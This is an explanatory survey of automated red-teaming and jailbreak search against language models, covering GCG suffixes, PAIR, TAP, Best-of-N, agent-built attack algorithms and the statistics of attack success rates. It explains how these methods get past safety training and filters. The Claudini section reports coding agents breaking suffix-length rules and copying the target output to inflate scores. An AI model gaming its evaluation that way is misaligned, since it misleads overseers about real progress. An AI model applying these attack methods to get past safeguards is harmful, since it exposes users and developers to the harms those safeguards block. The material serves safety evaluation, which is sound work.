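The KL penalty counters collapse by keeping the attacker close to its starting point, but this also limits how much the attacker can improve. The trade-off appears in Perez and colleagues' results at three penalty strengths, and Hong and colleagues found no setting that produced both successful and varied attacks.

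*Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) instead changes the goal of training, so that the attacker learns to write each question with a probability proportional to its reward. In the example above, the attacker would write the first question 53% of the time and the second 47%.

### Attempts to keep the variety

Hong and colleagues kept the usual goal but added a reward for novelty, borrowing from research on curiosity in robots and game-playing programs. Their attacker loses reward when a question resembles anything it wrote earlier in training, in either wording or meaning. They measure similarity in wording with Self-BLEU and similarity in meaning with embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. A successful question therefore earns less reward each time the attacker repeats it. They also added a bonus for randomness, but this did little on its own, since an attacker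 can be random and still repeat the same few questions.

They tested this on the chat version of Llama 2. Meta had trained it to avoid toxic replies and reported that it gave none on an existing set of test prompts. The curiosity-driven attacker, a tiny model with 137 million weights, found 196 prompts whose replies a classifier scored as toxic.

*Active Attacks* (2025) gets a similar effect by changing the target. The researchers periodically train the target to resist the attacks found so far, so the attacker has to find different ones. In one comparison, they report a success rate more than 400 times that of earlier methods. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the earlier methods must have scored below 0.25%, which makes the multiple sound more impressive than it is.

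*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model as the attacker without training it. The method keeps a grid of ten kinds of risk by ten styles of attack, with one prompt in each of the 100 cells. At each step, the program takes a prompt from the grid, and the attacker rewrites it to fit another cell. The target model answers the new prompt, and a judge model compares that answer with the target's answer to the cell's current prompt. Whichever prompt drew the more harmful answer stays in the cell. A prompt that works for fraud can therefore become the starting point for one about violence.

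After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked on Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models. This figure counts only the winning prompt in each cell and leaves out the discarded attempts, so it is not a success rate per attempt or per request.

A grid doesn't guarantee variety, because slight variations of one good prompt can fill many cells. Samvelyan and colleagues therefore discard any rewrite that is too similar to its parent. Without this filter, the success rate rose to 99%, but Self-BLEU, which measures how similar the prompts are to each other on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.42 to 0.79.

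They also trained Llama 2 on 1,200 of the prompts, paired with refusals. The success rate on 300 other prompts from the same search, held back from training, fell from 92% to 0.3%. When they ran the whole search again on the retrained model, the success rate reached 39%. A developer who tested only the held-back prompts would have thought the problem nearly solved.

In *RainbowPlus* (2025), each cell keeps every prompt that scores well enough, so a slightly better attack no longer replaces a good one. The categories are still a limit because people choose them in advance. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) drops the grid and groups prompts by the similarity of their text.

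Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI first had a language model write a long and varied list of goals, each with its own test of success, and then trained an attacker to achieve them. For jailbreaks, they drew the goals from an Anthropic collection of human attempts, so people supplied much of the variety.

The researchers found that attacks with different goals tended to share a style, such as a request for a satirical article. So they had the attacker write several attacks in a row for each goal, and rewarded each attack for differing from the most similar earlier one. To compare style rather than topic, they subtracted the part of each attack's embedding that reflected the goals. They also had to penalize length, because the attacker could raise its variety score by adding irrelevant text.

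The table gives results for jailbreaks of GPT-4 Turbo. The first column counts replies that OpenAI's general moderation filter flagged, and the second counts replies that met the attacker's specific goal.

| Attacker | Flagged by the filter | Met the specific goal | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, filter reward only | 96% | 0% | 0.02 |
| With the curiosity reward | 69% | 1% | 0.08 |
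| With a test for each goal | 89% | 15% | 0.11 |
| Several attacks in a row | 86% | 3% | 0.15 |
| Several in a row, rewarded for style | 79% | 3% | 0.14 |

Judged against the base request, as in the second column, the last two attackers succeeded 3% of the time. They had mostly learned to get something objectionable out of the model, whatever the goal was. Judged by the filter, their results are good, since they gave up some success for about seven times the variety of the first attacker. The method did better on prompt injection, where only the specific test measured success. The style-rewarded attacker succeeded 35% of the time there, compared with 2% for an untrained one.

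The curiosity method also did worse here than in Hong and colleagues' own tests. Its results varied widely between runs, and Beutel and colleagues say its attacks looked fairly uniform to the human eye despite a reasonable variety score.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) also rewards attacks for differing from a reference set. This made attacks slightly less successful on the kinds of goal used in training and more successful on other kinds. With some settings, though, the extra reward made training collapse completely, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

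Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) argue in *AutoRed* that attacks tend to stay close in meaning to the prompts they start from, so they give their attacker descriptions of imaginary people instead of a list of goals. Their hardest set of prompts succeeded on GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with at most 3% for any of four human-written sets. The comparison is unfair because the hardest set contains only prompts that a scoring model had rated as most likely to succeed, while the human-written sets weren't selected this way.

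### Collapse in 2026

Mode collapse is still a problem. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trained an attacker and a defender together, and the attacker settled on a narrow set of framings. One technique kept its wording varied but didn't change its main strategy. The defender then struggled with jailbreaks unlike those it had trained on, including the years-old DAN. The researchers suggest the defender had seen too few kinds of attack.

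Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this narrowing over time. For each of 26 harmful requests, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks and calculated the average distance between their embeddings. Tava then divided the total of these averages by the untrained attacker's total to get the share of variety that remained. After 24 rounds of attacker training, that share was between 0.61 and 0.63 in all three runs, while the first-attempt success rate had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points.

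In two of the runs, variety rose well above its starting level, to 1.41 and 1.66, before falling, so an early check would have shown no decline. Tava decided to stop training after seeing that the results had passed the chosen threshold, which makes the reported margins of error somewhat less reliable. The follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), found that training the defender as well delays the decline in variety but doesn't prevent it.

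### The limits of the classifier

One objection to the approach is that it can find only what its classifier recognizes. Perez and colleagues accept much of this, pointing out that a classifier for hate speech won't notice misinformation and that a flawed one may miss whole kinds of failure.

But the objection applies to the classifier, not the questions. The 1,709 leaks of training data came from the same 500,000 questions written to look for offensive language. The team found the leaks by searching the replies for matching words, which required no trained classifier. A developer who keeps the replies can check them for a new kind of harm whenever somebody thinks of one. This helps less with reinforcement learning, because the classifier then also shapes which questions the attacker writes.

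The opposite error may be worse. An attacker rewarded by a classifier can succeed by fooling the classifier, without finding any fault in the target. Hong and colleagues print four of their 196 successes against Llama 2 as examples. The top-scoring one, which the classifier rated 94% likely to be toxic, is a polite explanation that a language model can't become a doctor. Another reply denies that a Chinese cook has a personal life. That is insulting, but most people wouldn't call any of the four replies toxic. The total of 196 is therefore not a reliable count of toxic replies.

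Classifiers can also pick up accidental patterns. Perez and colleagues' classifier at first flagged 3.5 times as many questions from the attacker as replies from Gopher. A hostile human had always spoken first in its training data, so it had learned to associate the opening message with offence. The researchers corrected this by adding "Hello" before each question when scoring it.

Changing the judge can change a result substantially. Samvelyan and colleagues tried 1,000 prompts aimed at 100 specific harmful requests. One classifier counted at least one success on 7 of the 100 requests, and another on 41. In a separate test on cyberattacks, an automatic judge passed every prompt in the grid for all four target models, while human experts accepted between 80% and 94%.

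## Automated search for a working jailbreak

Perez and colleagues looked for any question that would draw a bad reply. A tester may instead want to know whether a user could get the model to answer one particular base request. The tester then needs to find only one input that works, so mode collapse matters less.

Most methods run the same loop. The program proposes candidate inputs, scores them, and uses the best to guide its next proposals. It stops at the first success or when it reaches its limit on attempts. Scoring is the hard part. Early in a search the model refuses nearly everything, and if every refusal scores zero, the program can't rank the candidates by how close they came. The methods differ mainly in how they address this problem.

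### GCG: choosing tokens with gradients

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It leaves the base request alone and adds a string of tokens after it, called a suffix. To get a useful score, GCG ignores the model's actual reply and calculates how likely the model was to begin by agreeing and repeating the request. If x is the request plus the suffix, and t is that agreeable opening, the score is a loss, and lower is better:

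L(x) = −log p(t | x)

Suppose a new suffix raises the probability of the opening from one in a million to one in a thousand. The model will still refuse, but the loss falls from 13.8 to 6.9, so the program can measure the progress. The opening has to repeat the request because a suffix could otherwise make "sure" more likely just by changing the subject. Wei and colleagues had tried to get the same kind of opening by asking for it in plain words, so the goal of the search is a human idea.

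The suffix had 20 tokens in the main experiments. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, there are about 640,000 ways to swap one of them, which is too many to test at every step. The gradient estimates how much each swap would lower the loss without running the model on each one. GCG uses these estimates to shortlist 256 tokens for each position, or 5,120 swaps in total. It picks 512 of these at random, runs the model on each to get the exact loss, and keeps the best. Repeating this 500 times takes 256,000 trials. GCG requires white-box access because it needs gradients.

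Zou and colleagues tested 100 harmful requests on small versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, an open chat model trained on conversations with ChatGPT. When GCG computed a separate suffix for each request, it succeeded on 99 with Vicuna and 56 with Llama 2. When it computed one suffix for 25 requests together, that suffix worked on 98% of 100 new requests with Vicuna and 84% with Llama 2. An older method called AutoPrompt, which differs only slightly from GCG in that it considers one position at each step, reached 98% and 35% with the same number of trials.

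People had already written jailbreaks that worked for many different requests, but GCG's suffixes are mostly gibberish that a person would have had no reason to type. Zou and colleagues point out that safety training had concentrated on the tricks people use. One suffix, however, contained a garbled instruction to begin the reply by agreeing, so the search had partly rediscovered a trick people already used.

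The suffixes also worked on closed models, which GCG had no access to. The table shows how suffixes computed on Vicuna and another open model, Guanaco, performed on 388 requests.

| Target | Plain request | One suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 (Google) | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

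The last column shows the percentage of requests that succeeded within four attempts, and PaLM-2 had eight chances to answer each attempt. The paper's text gives somewhat higher figures for GPT-3.5 (87.9%) and GPT-4 (53.6%) than its table does.

Zou and colleagues suggest that the attack did well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers and so shared some of its weaknesses. That can't be the whole explanation, since the suffixes also worked on Claude 1 and PaLM-2. A longer search didn't always help, because success on the closed models rose during the first half of the run and then began to fall as the suffix became too closely fitted to the open models.

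One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had still failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then worked.

### PAIR: an attacker model that revises its prompt

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) presents Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), an attack designed to need only black-box access and produce readable prompts. An attacker model receives the base request, some examples and instructions to use role play, logical argument or an appeal to authority. It writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge scores the attempt to decide whether it succeeded. After a failure, the attacker receives the prompt, the reply and the score, writes a short assessment and tries again. The target receives only the new prompt each time.

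PAIR avoids the scoring problem by giving the attacker model the target's refusal, which may show what triggered it. It runs 30 conversations for each request, with up to three attempts in each, for a maximum of 90 queries.

PAIR, using the open model Mixtral as the attacker, succeeded on 88 of 100 requests against Vicuna, 73 against Gemini Pro, 51 against GPT-3.5 and 48 against GPT-4. It succeeded on only 4 against Llama 2, 3 against Claude 1 and none against Claude 2. The successes on GPT-4 took an average of 23.7 queries, but this leaves out the failures. If each of the 52 failures used all 90 queries, the attack needed about 121 queries per success.

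That is still far fewer than GCG's 256,000 trials. An attack on Vicuna took about 34 seconds and cost less than three cents, while GCG needed nearly two hours on a high-end graphics chip.

Chao and colleagues also tried ten popular human-written templates, which succeeded on average 20% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 3% on GPT-4. They say the comparison with PAIR may not be fair, because they had picked the most successful templates. But it is also heavily biased in PAIR's favor, since PAIR had up to 90 attempts at each request and the template figures are averages over single attempts.

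Iterative refinement, for which PAIR is named, contributed less to its success than human input did. Most successes came on the first or second attempt in a conversation, and very long conversations did worse because the attacker got stuck repeating itself. Role play, which people had already used as the basis of DAN, accounted for 82 of the 88 successes on Vicuna. In a separate test, removing the examples from the attacker's instructions cut the success rate from 93% to 76%.

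More capable models weren't necessarily better attackers. GPT-3.5 succeeded on only 69% of requests when it attacked Vicuna, a lower rate than Mixtral or even Vicuna achieved. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's safety training interfered.

### TAP: branching and pruning

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) found two faults in PAIR. PAIR's parallel conversations all start from the same instructions, so many begin with nearly the same idea, and most of the prompts its attacker wrote had drifted away from the base request. The paper's method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), also needs only black-box access. It writes several revisions of each prompt and discards the bad ones, a procedure that *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes as beam search.

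In the main experiments, TAP wrote four revisions of each prompt, kept at most ten prompts after each round and ran for at most ten rounds. Here is how one round might go, starting with ten prompts that survived the round before:

1. The attacker model writes four revisions of each prompt, making 40 candidates.
2. An evaluator model checks whether each candidate still asks for the same thing as the base request. Suppose it rejects 24, leaving 16.
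3. The program sends those 16 to the target, which takes 16 queries, and the evaluator scores each reply from 1 to 10. A score of 10 counts as a jailbreak and ends the search.
4. If no reply scores 10, the program keeps the ten highest-scoring prompts and discards the other six. The next round starts from those ten.

The counts of 24 and 16 are made up for illustration. Without the check in step 2, this round would have taken 40 queries. Over the whole search, the settings limit TAP to 400 queries per request.

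The next table compares the three methods on 50 requests. The figures in brackets are the average number of queries divided by the success rate, which gives the queries per success, including those spent on failures. GCG's results are from an earlier test by Chao and colleagues. GCG can't attack the closed models directly.

| Target | GCG | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 98% (about 260,000) | 94% (16) | 98% (12) |
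| Llama 2 | 54% (about 470,000) | 0% | 4% (1,660) |
| GPT-4 | n/a | 60% (66) | 90% (32) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | n/a | 44% (107) | 84% (27) |
| GPT-4o | n/a | 78% (52) | 94% (17) |
| Claude 3 Opus | n/a | 24% (229) | 60% (194) |

TAP beat PAIR on every target, but the size of its lead depended partly on the judge. GPT-4 served as both TAP's evaluator and the final judge, and it wrongly counted 13% of failures as successes. TAP's lead on GPT-4 Turbo was 40 percentage points by GPT-4's labels, but 18 when Mehrotra and colleagues labelled the replies themselves.

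On Llama 2, GCG succeeded far more often than either method that writes readable prompts, which suggests that its gibberish exploited a weakness that readable prompts couldn't. But this evidence is uncertain, because GCG succeeded on only 2% of requests with the same model in the published comparison with PAIR. That comparison used different requests and a different judge.

The researchers tested branching and pruning separately on GPT-4 Turbo:

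| Version | Success rate | Average queries per request |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| Without pruning off-topic prompts | 72% | 55.4 |
| Without branching | 48% | 33.1 |

Branching improved success more than pruning did. The version without branching had plenty of attempts, since it started afresh 40 times on each request, and a request counted as broken if any attempt worked. Pruning mainly saved queries. It also seems to have raised success a little, because without it off-topic prompts can take up the ten places and push out better ones. However, there were only 50 requests, so the difference between 84% with pruning and 72% without it is six requests.

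Mehrotra and colleagues found that an off-topic prompt in the attacker's history made its next prompt more likely to be off-topic as well.

Readable prompts are also harder to filter out. A developer can block gibberish with a perplexity filter, which rejects text to which a language model assigns very low probability. When Chao and colleagues added one to Vicuna, GCG's success rate fell from 56% to 3%, while PAIR's fell only from 88% to 81%. They had generated the attacks without the filter in place, so they didn't measure how well GCG would do if it were also optimized to produce probable text.

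### Jailbreak-Zero: many proposals and no strategies

PAIR and TAP both depend on human-written instructions for jailbreaking a model. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) leaves these out. It gives the attacker model only the base request, or a written safety policy, and has the model generate between 1,000 and 10,000 prompts in one go, without refining them. Most of the prompts can fail as long as a few succeed.

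Trying thousands of prompts on a commercial model would be slow and expensive, so the program first tries them on a surrogate, such as the small open model Llama 3 8B. The program samples five replies to each prompt and keeps the prompt only if a judge model classifies all five as harmful. It then tries the remaining prompts on the commercial model.

On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the method succeeded on 99.5% of requests against GPT-4o and 96.0% against Claude 3.5, compared with 39.0% and 3.0% for PAIR and 12.5% and 3.0% for GCG. Both models were already old by 2026, and the methods had very different budgets, since PAIR normally stops after 90 queries, but this is still a good result for a method with so little human guidance. On a version of Llama 3 with added protection against jailbreaks, the method succeeded on 83% of requests, compared with 22% for PAIR and 2% for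 GCG.

"No human strategies" describes only the attacker's instructions. The attacker is a language model trained on human writing, which may well include discussions of jailbreaking. So the result doesn't show that the attacker came up with its approaches independently of human ones.

An attacker that starts from a policy also needs no list of base requests, because it can look for any reply that breaks, say, the rule on hate speech. Hu and colleagues argue that if a test uses a fixed list, developers may train a model to refuse the requests on that list without making it safer in general. For this kind of attack, Hu and colleagues count how many successful prompts differ in wording and how many topics those prompts cover, so mode collapse matters here too.

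### Which attacks transfer

The success of GCG's suffixes on closed models was one of the main surprises of 2023, but the suffixes worked less often in later tests. Chao and colleagues tested suffixes that had worked on Vicuna and found that 57% worked on GPT-3.5, 4% on GPT-4 and none on either version of Claude. Mehrotra and colleagues found that 4 of 50 worked on GPT-3.5 and none on GPT-4. They suspect that OpenAI had updated its models in the meantime. Zou and colleagues had warned the developers before publishing and expected their examples to stop working.

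Readable prompts transferred better in these tests, though much depended on the direction of transfer. Of 45 TAP prompts that had worked on GPT-4, 29 also worked on the weaker Vicuna, but only 7 of the 49 that had worked on Vicuna also worked on GPT-4. None of the prompts found on GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo or Vicuna worked on Llama 2, which was smaller than any of the commercial models but had stricter safety training. Transfer seems to depend on how hard the target model is to jailbreak rather than on its size.

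Newer work finds the same asymmetry. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), attacks found on a 70-billion-parameter model succeeded against an 8-billion-parameter model 92% of the time within four attempts. Attacks found on other models did much worse against a 120-billion-parameter model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a similar result for prompt injection, using attacks from a public competition. None of the attacks that worked on the open model Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5, although 25% to 64% of them worked on other vulnerable models. Attacks that had succeeded against robust models transferred widely.

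One explanation is that simple tricks work on weakly defended models but well-defended models have learned to refuse them, so an attack that beats a well-defended model must exploit something more basic. A developer therefore can't learn much about a well-defended model by replaying attacks that worked on weakly defended ones. The success rate would probably be low even if the model had serious weaknesses of its own.

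Jailbreak-Zero is an exception, because most of its prompts worked on the intended targets even though they came from tests on a small model. This may be because it required five harmful replies out of five, which removed prompts that succeeded by luck. Jailbreak-Zero also had thousands of prompts to choose from.

Transfer can also depend on the model family. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) trained one AI agent to get another to misbehave. Without further training, the attacker succeeded 57.8% of the time on DeepSeek V3.1 and 56.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its success rate was much lower on families with more cautious safety training.

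### Attackers that train during the search

In PAIR and TAP, the attacker's weights never change, so it can use what it has found only by rereading its earlier attempts. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the attacker while it is working on a request, which is called test-time training (TTT). The attacker writes a batch of prompts, the program scores the replies, and a training step makes the better prompts more likely in the next batch. The attacker starts each new request with its original weights.

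To get around the scoring problem, Red-TTT gives partial credit for replies that go some way towards answering. It also changes the goal of training. Ordinary reinforcement learning would improve the average prompt, but here only the best one matters. The program therefore gives prompt i a weight that grows exponentially with its reward r:

w(i) = exp(βr(i)) / Σ exp(βr(j))

The program then subtracts the average weight from each prompt's weight. Prompts with a result above zero become more likely, and the rest become less likely. As β rises during the search, training focuses more on the few highest-scoring prompts. The program also keeps the best prompts from earlier batches and trains on them again.

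Hu and colleagues compared this with plain resampling, in which the same attacker writes the same number of prompts without training. They used 120 samples per request, four target models and three kinds of attacker. Training raised the average success rate from 55.9% to 72.4%, with gains of 9 to 23 percentage points across the 12 combinations of target and attacker. On Llama 3 8B, the simplest untrained attacker needed about 17 times as many samples to do as well.

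The comparison is convincing because both attackers start with the same weights and have the same budget. Red-TTT's reward uses a classifier that also helps judge the final result, so the attacker could partly be learning to exploit that classifier. But Red-TTT still did better when a Gemini model judged the replies by different criteria.

The method is fairly sensitive to changes, though. In tests on one combination, the full version reached 66%, and nearly every change to a single part lowered that to between 46% and 56%. Plain resampling reached 49%.

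PAIR averaged about 14% in the same experiments and TAP about 15%, and plain resampling beat both in all 12 combinations. These results are very different from those in 2023. The budget may partly explain TAP's result, because it counts the prompts an attacker writes, not the queries it sends. TAP saves queries by discarding some of the prompts it writes, so it could use up 120 samples in its fifth round. This doesn't explain PAIR's result, because PAIR sends every prompt it writes. The attacker was a small model with 7 billion weights, and it may have been bad at using a refusal to work out what to change.

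Partial credit doesn't help if the target refuses everything outright. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, make the target easier at first. They train a small set of changes to its weights, ΔW, that stops it refusing, and then add only part of this to the original weights W₀:

W = W₀ + αΔW

Training starts at α = 1, where the target hardly ever refuses. Each time the attacker's average score reaches a threshold, the program lowers α a little, until α reaches zero and the attacker faces the original model. Making the weakened versions requires the target's weights, so only the developer could do this with a closed model.

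The researchers tested the method on some of the most dangerous kinds of request, using ones that had resisted thousands of attempts. When they trained a separate attacker for each request, the curriculum had the highest average success rate in all 12 comparisons, while training directly against the original target succeeded in only one. But the curriculum's success rate per attempt ranged from below 1% to 61%, and some training runs never found a jailbreak.

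The curriculum did less well when one attacker had to learn several requests. With the open model Gemma 4, an attacker trained on eight requests succeeded in 44.2% of attempts at 39 new ones. A rival method reached 60.0%. It collects harmful replies from a weakened version of the target and rewards prompts that would make the original likely to give the same replies. On OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, even direct training did slightly better than the curriculum, at 56.4% compared with 54.3%. Burzyński and colleagues think a mixture of easy and hard requests may already act as a curriculum, because the attacker can learn from the easy ones first.

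### Agents that write the search program

*Claudini* (2026) automates the design of the search algorithm. The researchers gave AI coding agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, a library of more than 30 published GCG-style methods and asked them for a better one. An agent reads the earlier results, writes a new algorithm, runs it on a fixed computing budget and uses the outcome to plan the next version. The algorithm, rather than the agent, computes the suffixes. Like GCG, the resulting attacks need white-box access.

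One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that labels messages as safe or unsafe. An attack succeeded if the model labelled a harmful request as safe. On 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or materials, the best published method succeeded 47.5% of the time. The best algorithms from two separate runs of the agent reached 75% and 80%. Getting past the filter is only part of a jailbreak, because the attacker must still get an answer from the model behind it.

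The other test was prompt injection. The agents developed their algorithms on three small models, where the task was to make the models output random tokens. The researchers then tested the algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a larger model trained to resist prompt injection. The best ones made it print a set word instead of following the user's instruction in all 50 cases. The best published method, after automatic tuning, succeeded in 82% of them. The agents had never worked on this model or this task, so they had found better ways to search and not just a weakness in one target.

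In *RedDarwin*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) did something similar for black-box attacks. They turned 47 published jailbreak methods into programs with a common format, and an AI agent revised them, combined them in pairs and wrote new ones. The agent could read full records of the attempts, including the failures. The system kept a new version only if it did better than the attacks it came from or resembled.

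Revision improved 44 of the 47 methods and raised their average success rate from 18.8% to 47.3%. Many of the methods had become nearly useless, but their basic ideas still worked in a new form. Shen and colleagues saw the same thing on a smaller scale in 2023, when typos and paraphrases made blocked prompts work again.

Ma and colleagues then let coding agents choose freely from the collection, with ten queries for each of 50 new requests. The agents succeeded on 100% of the requests against GPT-5.6 Sol, 92% against Claude Sonnet 5 and 80% against Gemini 3.8 Flash. FAR.AI had found that GPT-5.6 Sol held up well against attackers seeking help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The results don't necessarily conflict, because RedDarwin's requests came from a general benchmark, and developers probably guard more heavily against those three kinds of attack.

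Individual attacks transferred unevenly to Gemini 3.8 Flash. One that succeeded 96.5% of the time on the models used for development fell to 12% on Gemini. Another rose from 78% to 84%, the highest of any attack tested on Gemini. The attack that scored highest in development, at 100%, succeeded on only 66% of requests with Gemini, so a tester who had kept only that one would have underestimated how vulnerable Gemini was.

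### Invention and recombination

These agents mostly recombine human ideas. *Claudini* reports that its agents made most of their progress by merging parts of published methods and tuning the settings. Their few new ideas were mainly ways to get a search moving again after it had stopped improving. In one test, the agents had no library, only GCG and an internet connection. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a best loss of 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the library, and it got that far partly by finding another published method online. GPT-5.5 also did much worse without the library, at 6.03 compared with 1.06.

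The agents were more original in finding ways around the rules. After Claude ran out of real improvements, it began making the suffix longer than the rules allowed and starting each search from the previous best answer. These changes lowered the training loss but didn't help on new requests. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 began copying the required output into the starting input, which gave a very good score without a better algorithm. The researchers told it to stop and left that version out of the main comparison.

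They argue that their set-up may partly explain the lack of new ideas. An agent could test only complete attacks, whereas a human researcher would try out half-formed ideas and look closely at why they fail. They therefore treat the results as a lower bound on what such agents can do. That seems reasonable, but it is a claim about future systems that the experiment did not test.

RedDarwin offers a more direct comparison, because its agent also wrote ten attacks without starting from particular parent attacks. The three best of these averaged about 97% on the models and requests used for development, the same as the three best combinations of older attacks. On new requests, with three models not used in development added, the combinations averaged 85% and the new attacks 72%. Three attacks of each kind is a very small sample. The agent had also seen the whole collection before it wrote the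 new attacks, so they may draw heavily on earlier work too.

Human researchers recombine ideas too. Zou and colleagues say that all the main elements of GCG already existed in similar forms, and that combining them carefully made it work. GCG still produced a kind of jailbreak that people hadn't found by hand. An automated search can therefore expose new weaknesses without inventing a new method, if it can try combinations that people haven't had the time or patience to test.

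## Best-of-N: the same request, thousands of times

Best-of-N jailbreaking makes small random changes to a harmful request, sends it to the model, and repeats with new changes until the model gives a harmful answer or the limit of N attempts is reached. It needs only black-box access, and it relies on many attempts rather than using earlier failures to choose later changes.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tried this with 159 HarmBench requests. For text, the program scrambled letters, changed capitals at random and altered some characters, while keeping the request readable. For models that accept images, it drew the request in varying fonts, sizes and colours. For models that accept speech, it changed the speed, pitch, volume and background noise of a recording. It made up to 10,000 attempts at each text request and up to 7,200 at each image or speech request.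 GPT-4o judged the replies, and the researchers checked every flagged reply by hand. They counted a reply as a success if it gave relevant information, even if incomplete.

| Target | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 56% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | n/a |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |

Asked once in plain text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered none. The attack also succeeded on 52% of requests against a version of Llama 3 8B with an added defence called circuit breakers. Within a hundred attempts per request, it succeeded on 41% of the requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% on GPT-4o. The GPT-4o run cost $9.

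With 500 attempts per request, random changes succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as repeating the plain text, depending on the model. But a person who studied the successful prompts would find no technique to reuse. The researchers saw no significant relationship between the changes that worked and the content of the request, and when they sent a successful text prompt again, it drew a harmful reply only about 30% of the time.

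### The chance of at least one success

Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.0005 of getting an answer, the chance of at least one answer in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.9995^1,000, or about 39%. With 10,000 attempts it is over 99%. A person who tried the request 20 times would have a 1% chance of getting an answer, and would probably conclude that the model refuses it. Even 100 refusals in a row are weak evidence of that, because a request with p = 3% still has about a 5% chance of being refused 100 times in a row.

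The formula works only if the attempts actually differ. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Depth, Not Breadth* that 100 attempts in one of their tests amounted to a single attempt repeated, because the prompt never changed and they had set the target's temperature, which controls how random its replies are, to zero. They raised the temperature and reran all the tests. The formula also doesn't fit an attacker that learns from its failures, such as PAIR, because p then changes from one attempt to the next.

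### Why the average is not enough

A benchmark contains many requests, and each has its own p. The table shows three imaginary sets of 100 requests. In all three, the average chance of success on one attempt is 1%.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request at 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| Ten requests at 10%, the rest at zero | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
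| One request at 100%, the rest at zero | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A tester who made one attempt per request couldn't tell these sets apart. For a given average p, the per-request rate is highest when every request has the same p, because further attempts at a request that has already succeeded add nothing. Putting the average into the formula therefore gives an upper limit on the per-request rate.

Zhang and colleagues report a real case of this from tests of two defences on the open model Gemma 2 9B. The first defence stopped 99.8% of single attempts and the second stopped 95.6%. After 100 attempts at each of 100 requests, 12 requests had succeeded against the first defence and 10 against the second. If all the requests had been equally likely to succeed on each attempt, about 18 and 99 would have succeeded. The second defence failed far more often on single attempts, but its failures must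 have been concentrated on a few requests.

When Chouldechova and colleagues varied the target model's temperature on 100 harmful requests, the average success rate on one attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the success probabilities for individual requests became much more varied. This is one reason they warn against comparing attack success rates that count repeated attempts differently.

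### How a spread of probabilities produces a power law

Hughes and colleagues found that their results roughly followed a power law:

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b)

Here a and b are constants fitted separately for each model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results, 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000, imply that b is about 0.28. At that value, multiplying the attempts by ten nearly halves −log(ASR). The success rate after 1,000 attempts would be about 62%, and each further tenfold increase in attempts would add less than the one before.

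This is slower than one might expect, since for a single request the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the overall curve is slow because it averages easy requests with very hard ones.

The simplest case is a set of requests whose p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share still unbroken after K attempts is:

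∫₀¹ (1 − p)^K dp = 1/(K + 1)

That is about 9% after 10 attempts, 1% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000. By contrast, a single request with p = 0.5 has only a 0.1% chance of failing all 10 attempts.

After K attempts, most of the requests still unbroken have a p below roughly 1/K. If p is spread evenly across requests, about 1/K of all requests fall below that level. More generally, if the density of requests near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), the share with p below 1/K is proportional to K^(−b), which is a power law. When the success rate is close to 100%, −log(ASR) is almost the same as the unbroken share. A small b means that many requests have a p very close to zero, so the unbroken share falls slowly as K grows.

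Schaeffer and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, a power law can arise only if the probabilities are spread this way near zero. This explains why success on Llama 3 8B, an exception in the original results, rose faster than a power law. Every request to that model succeeded within the limit, so there was no group of extremely hard requests to slow the curve.

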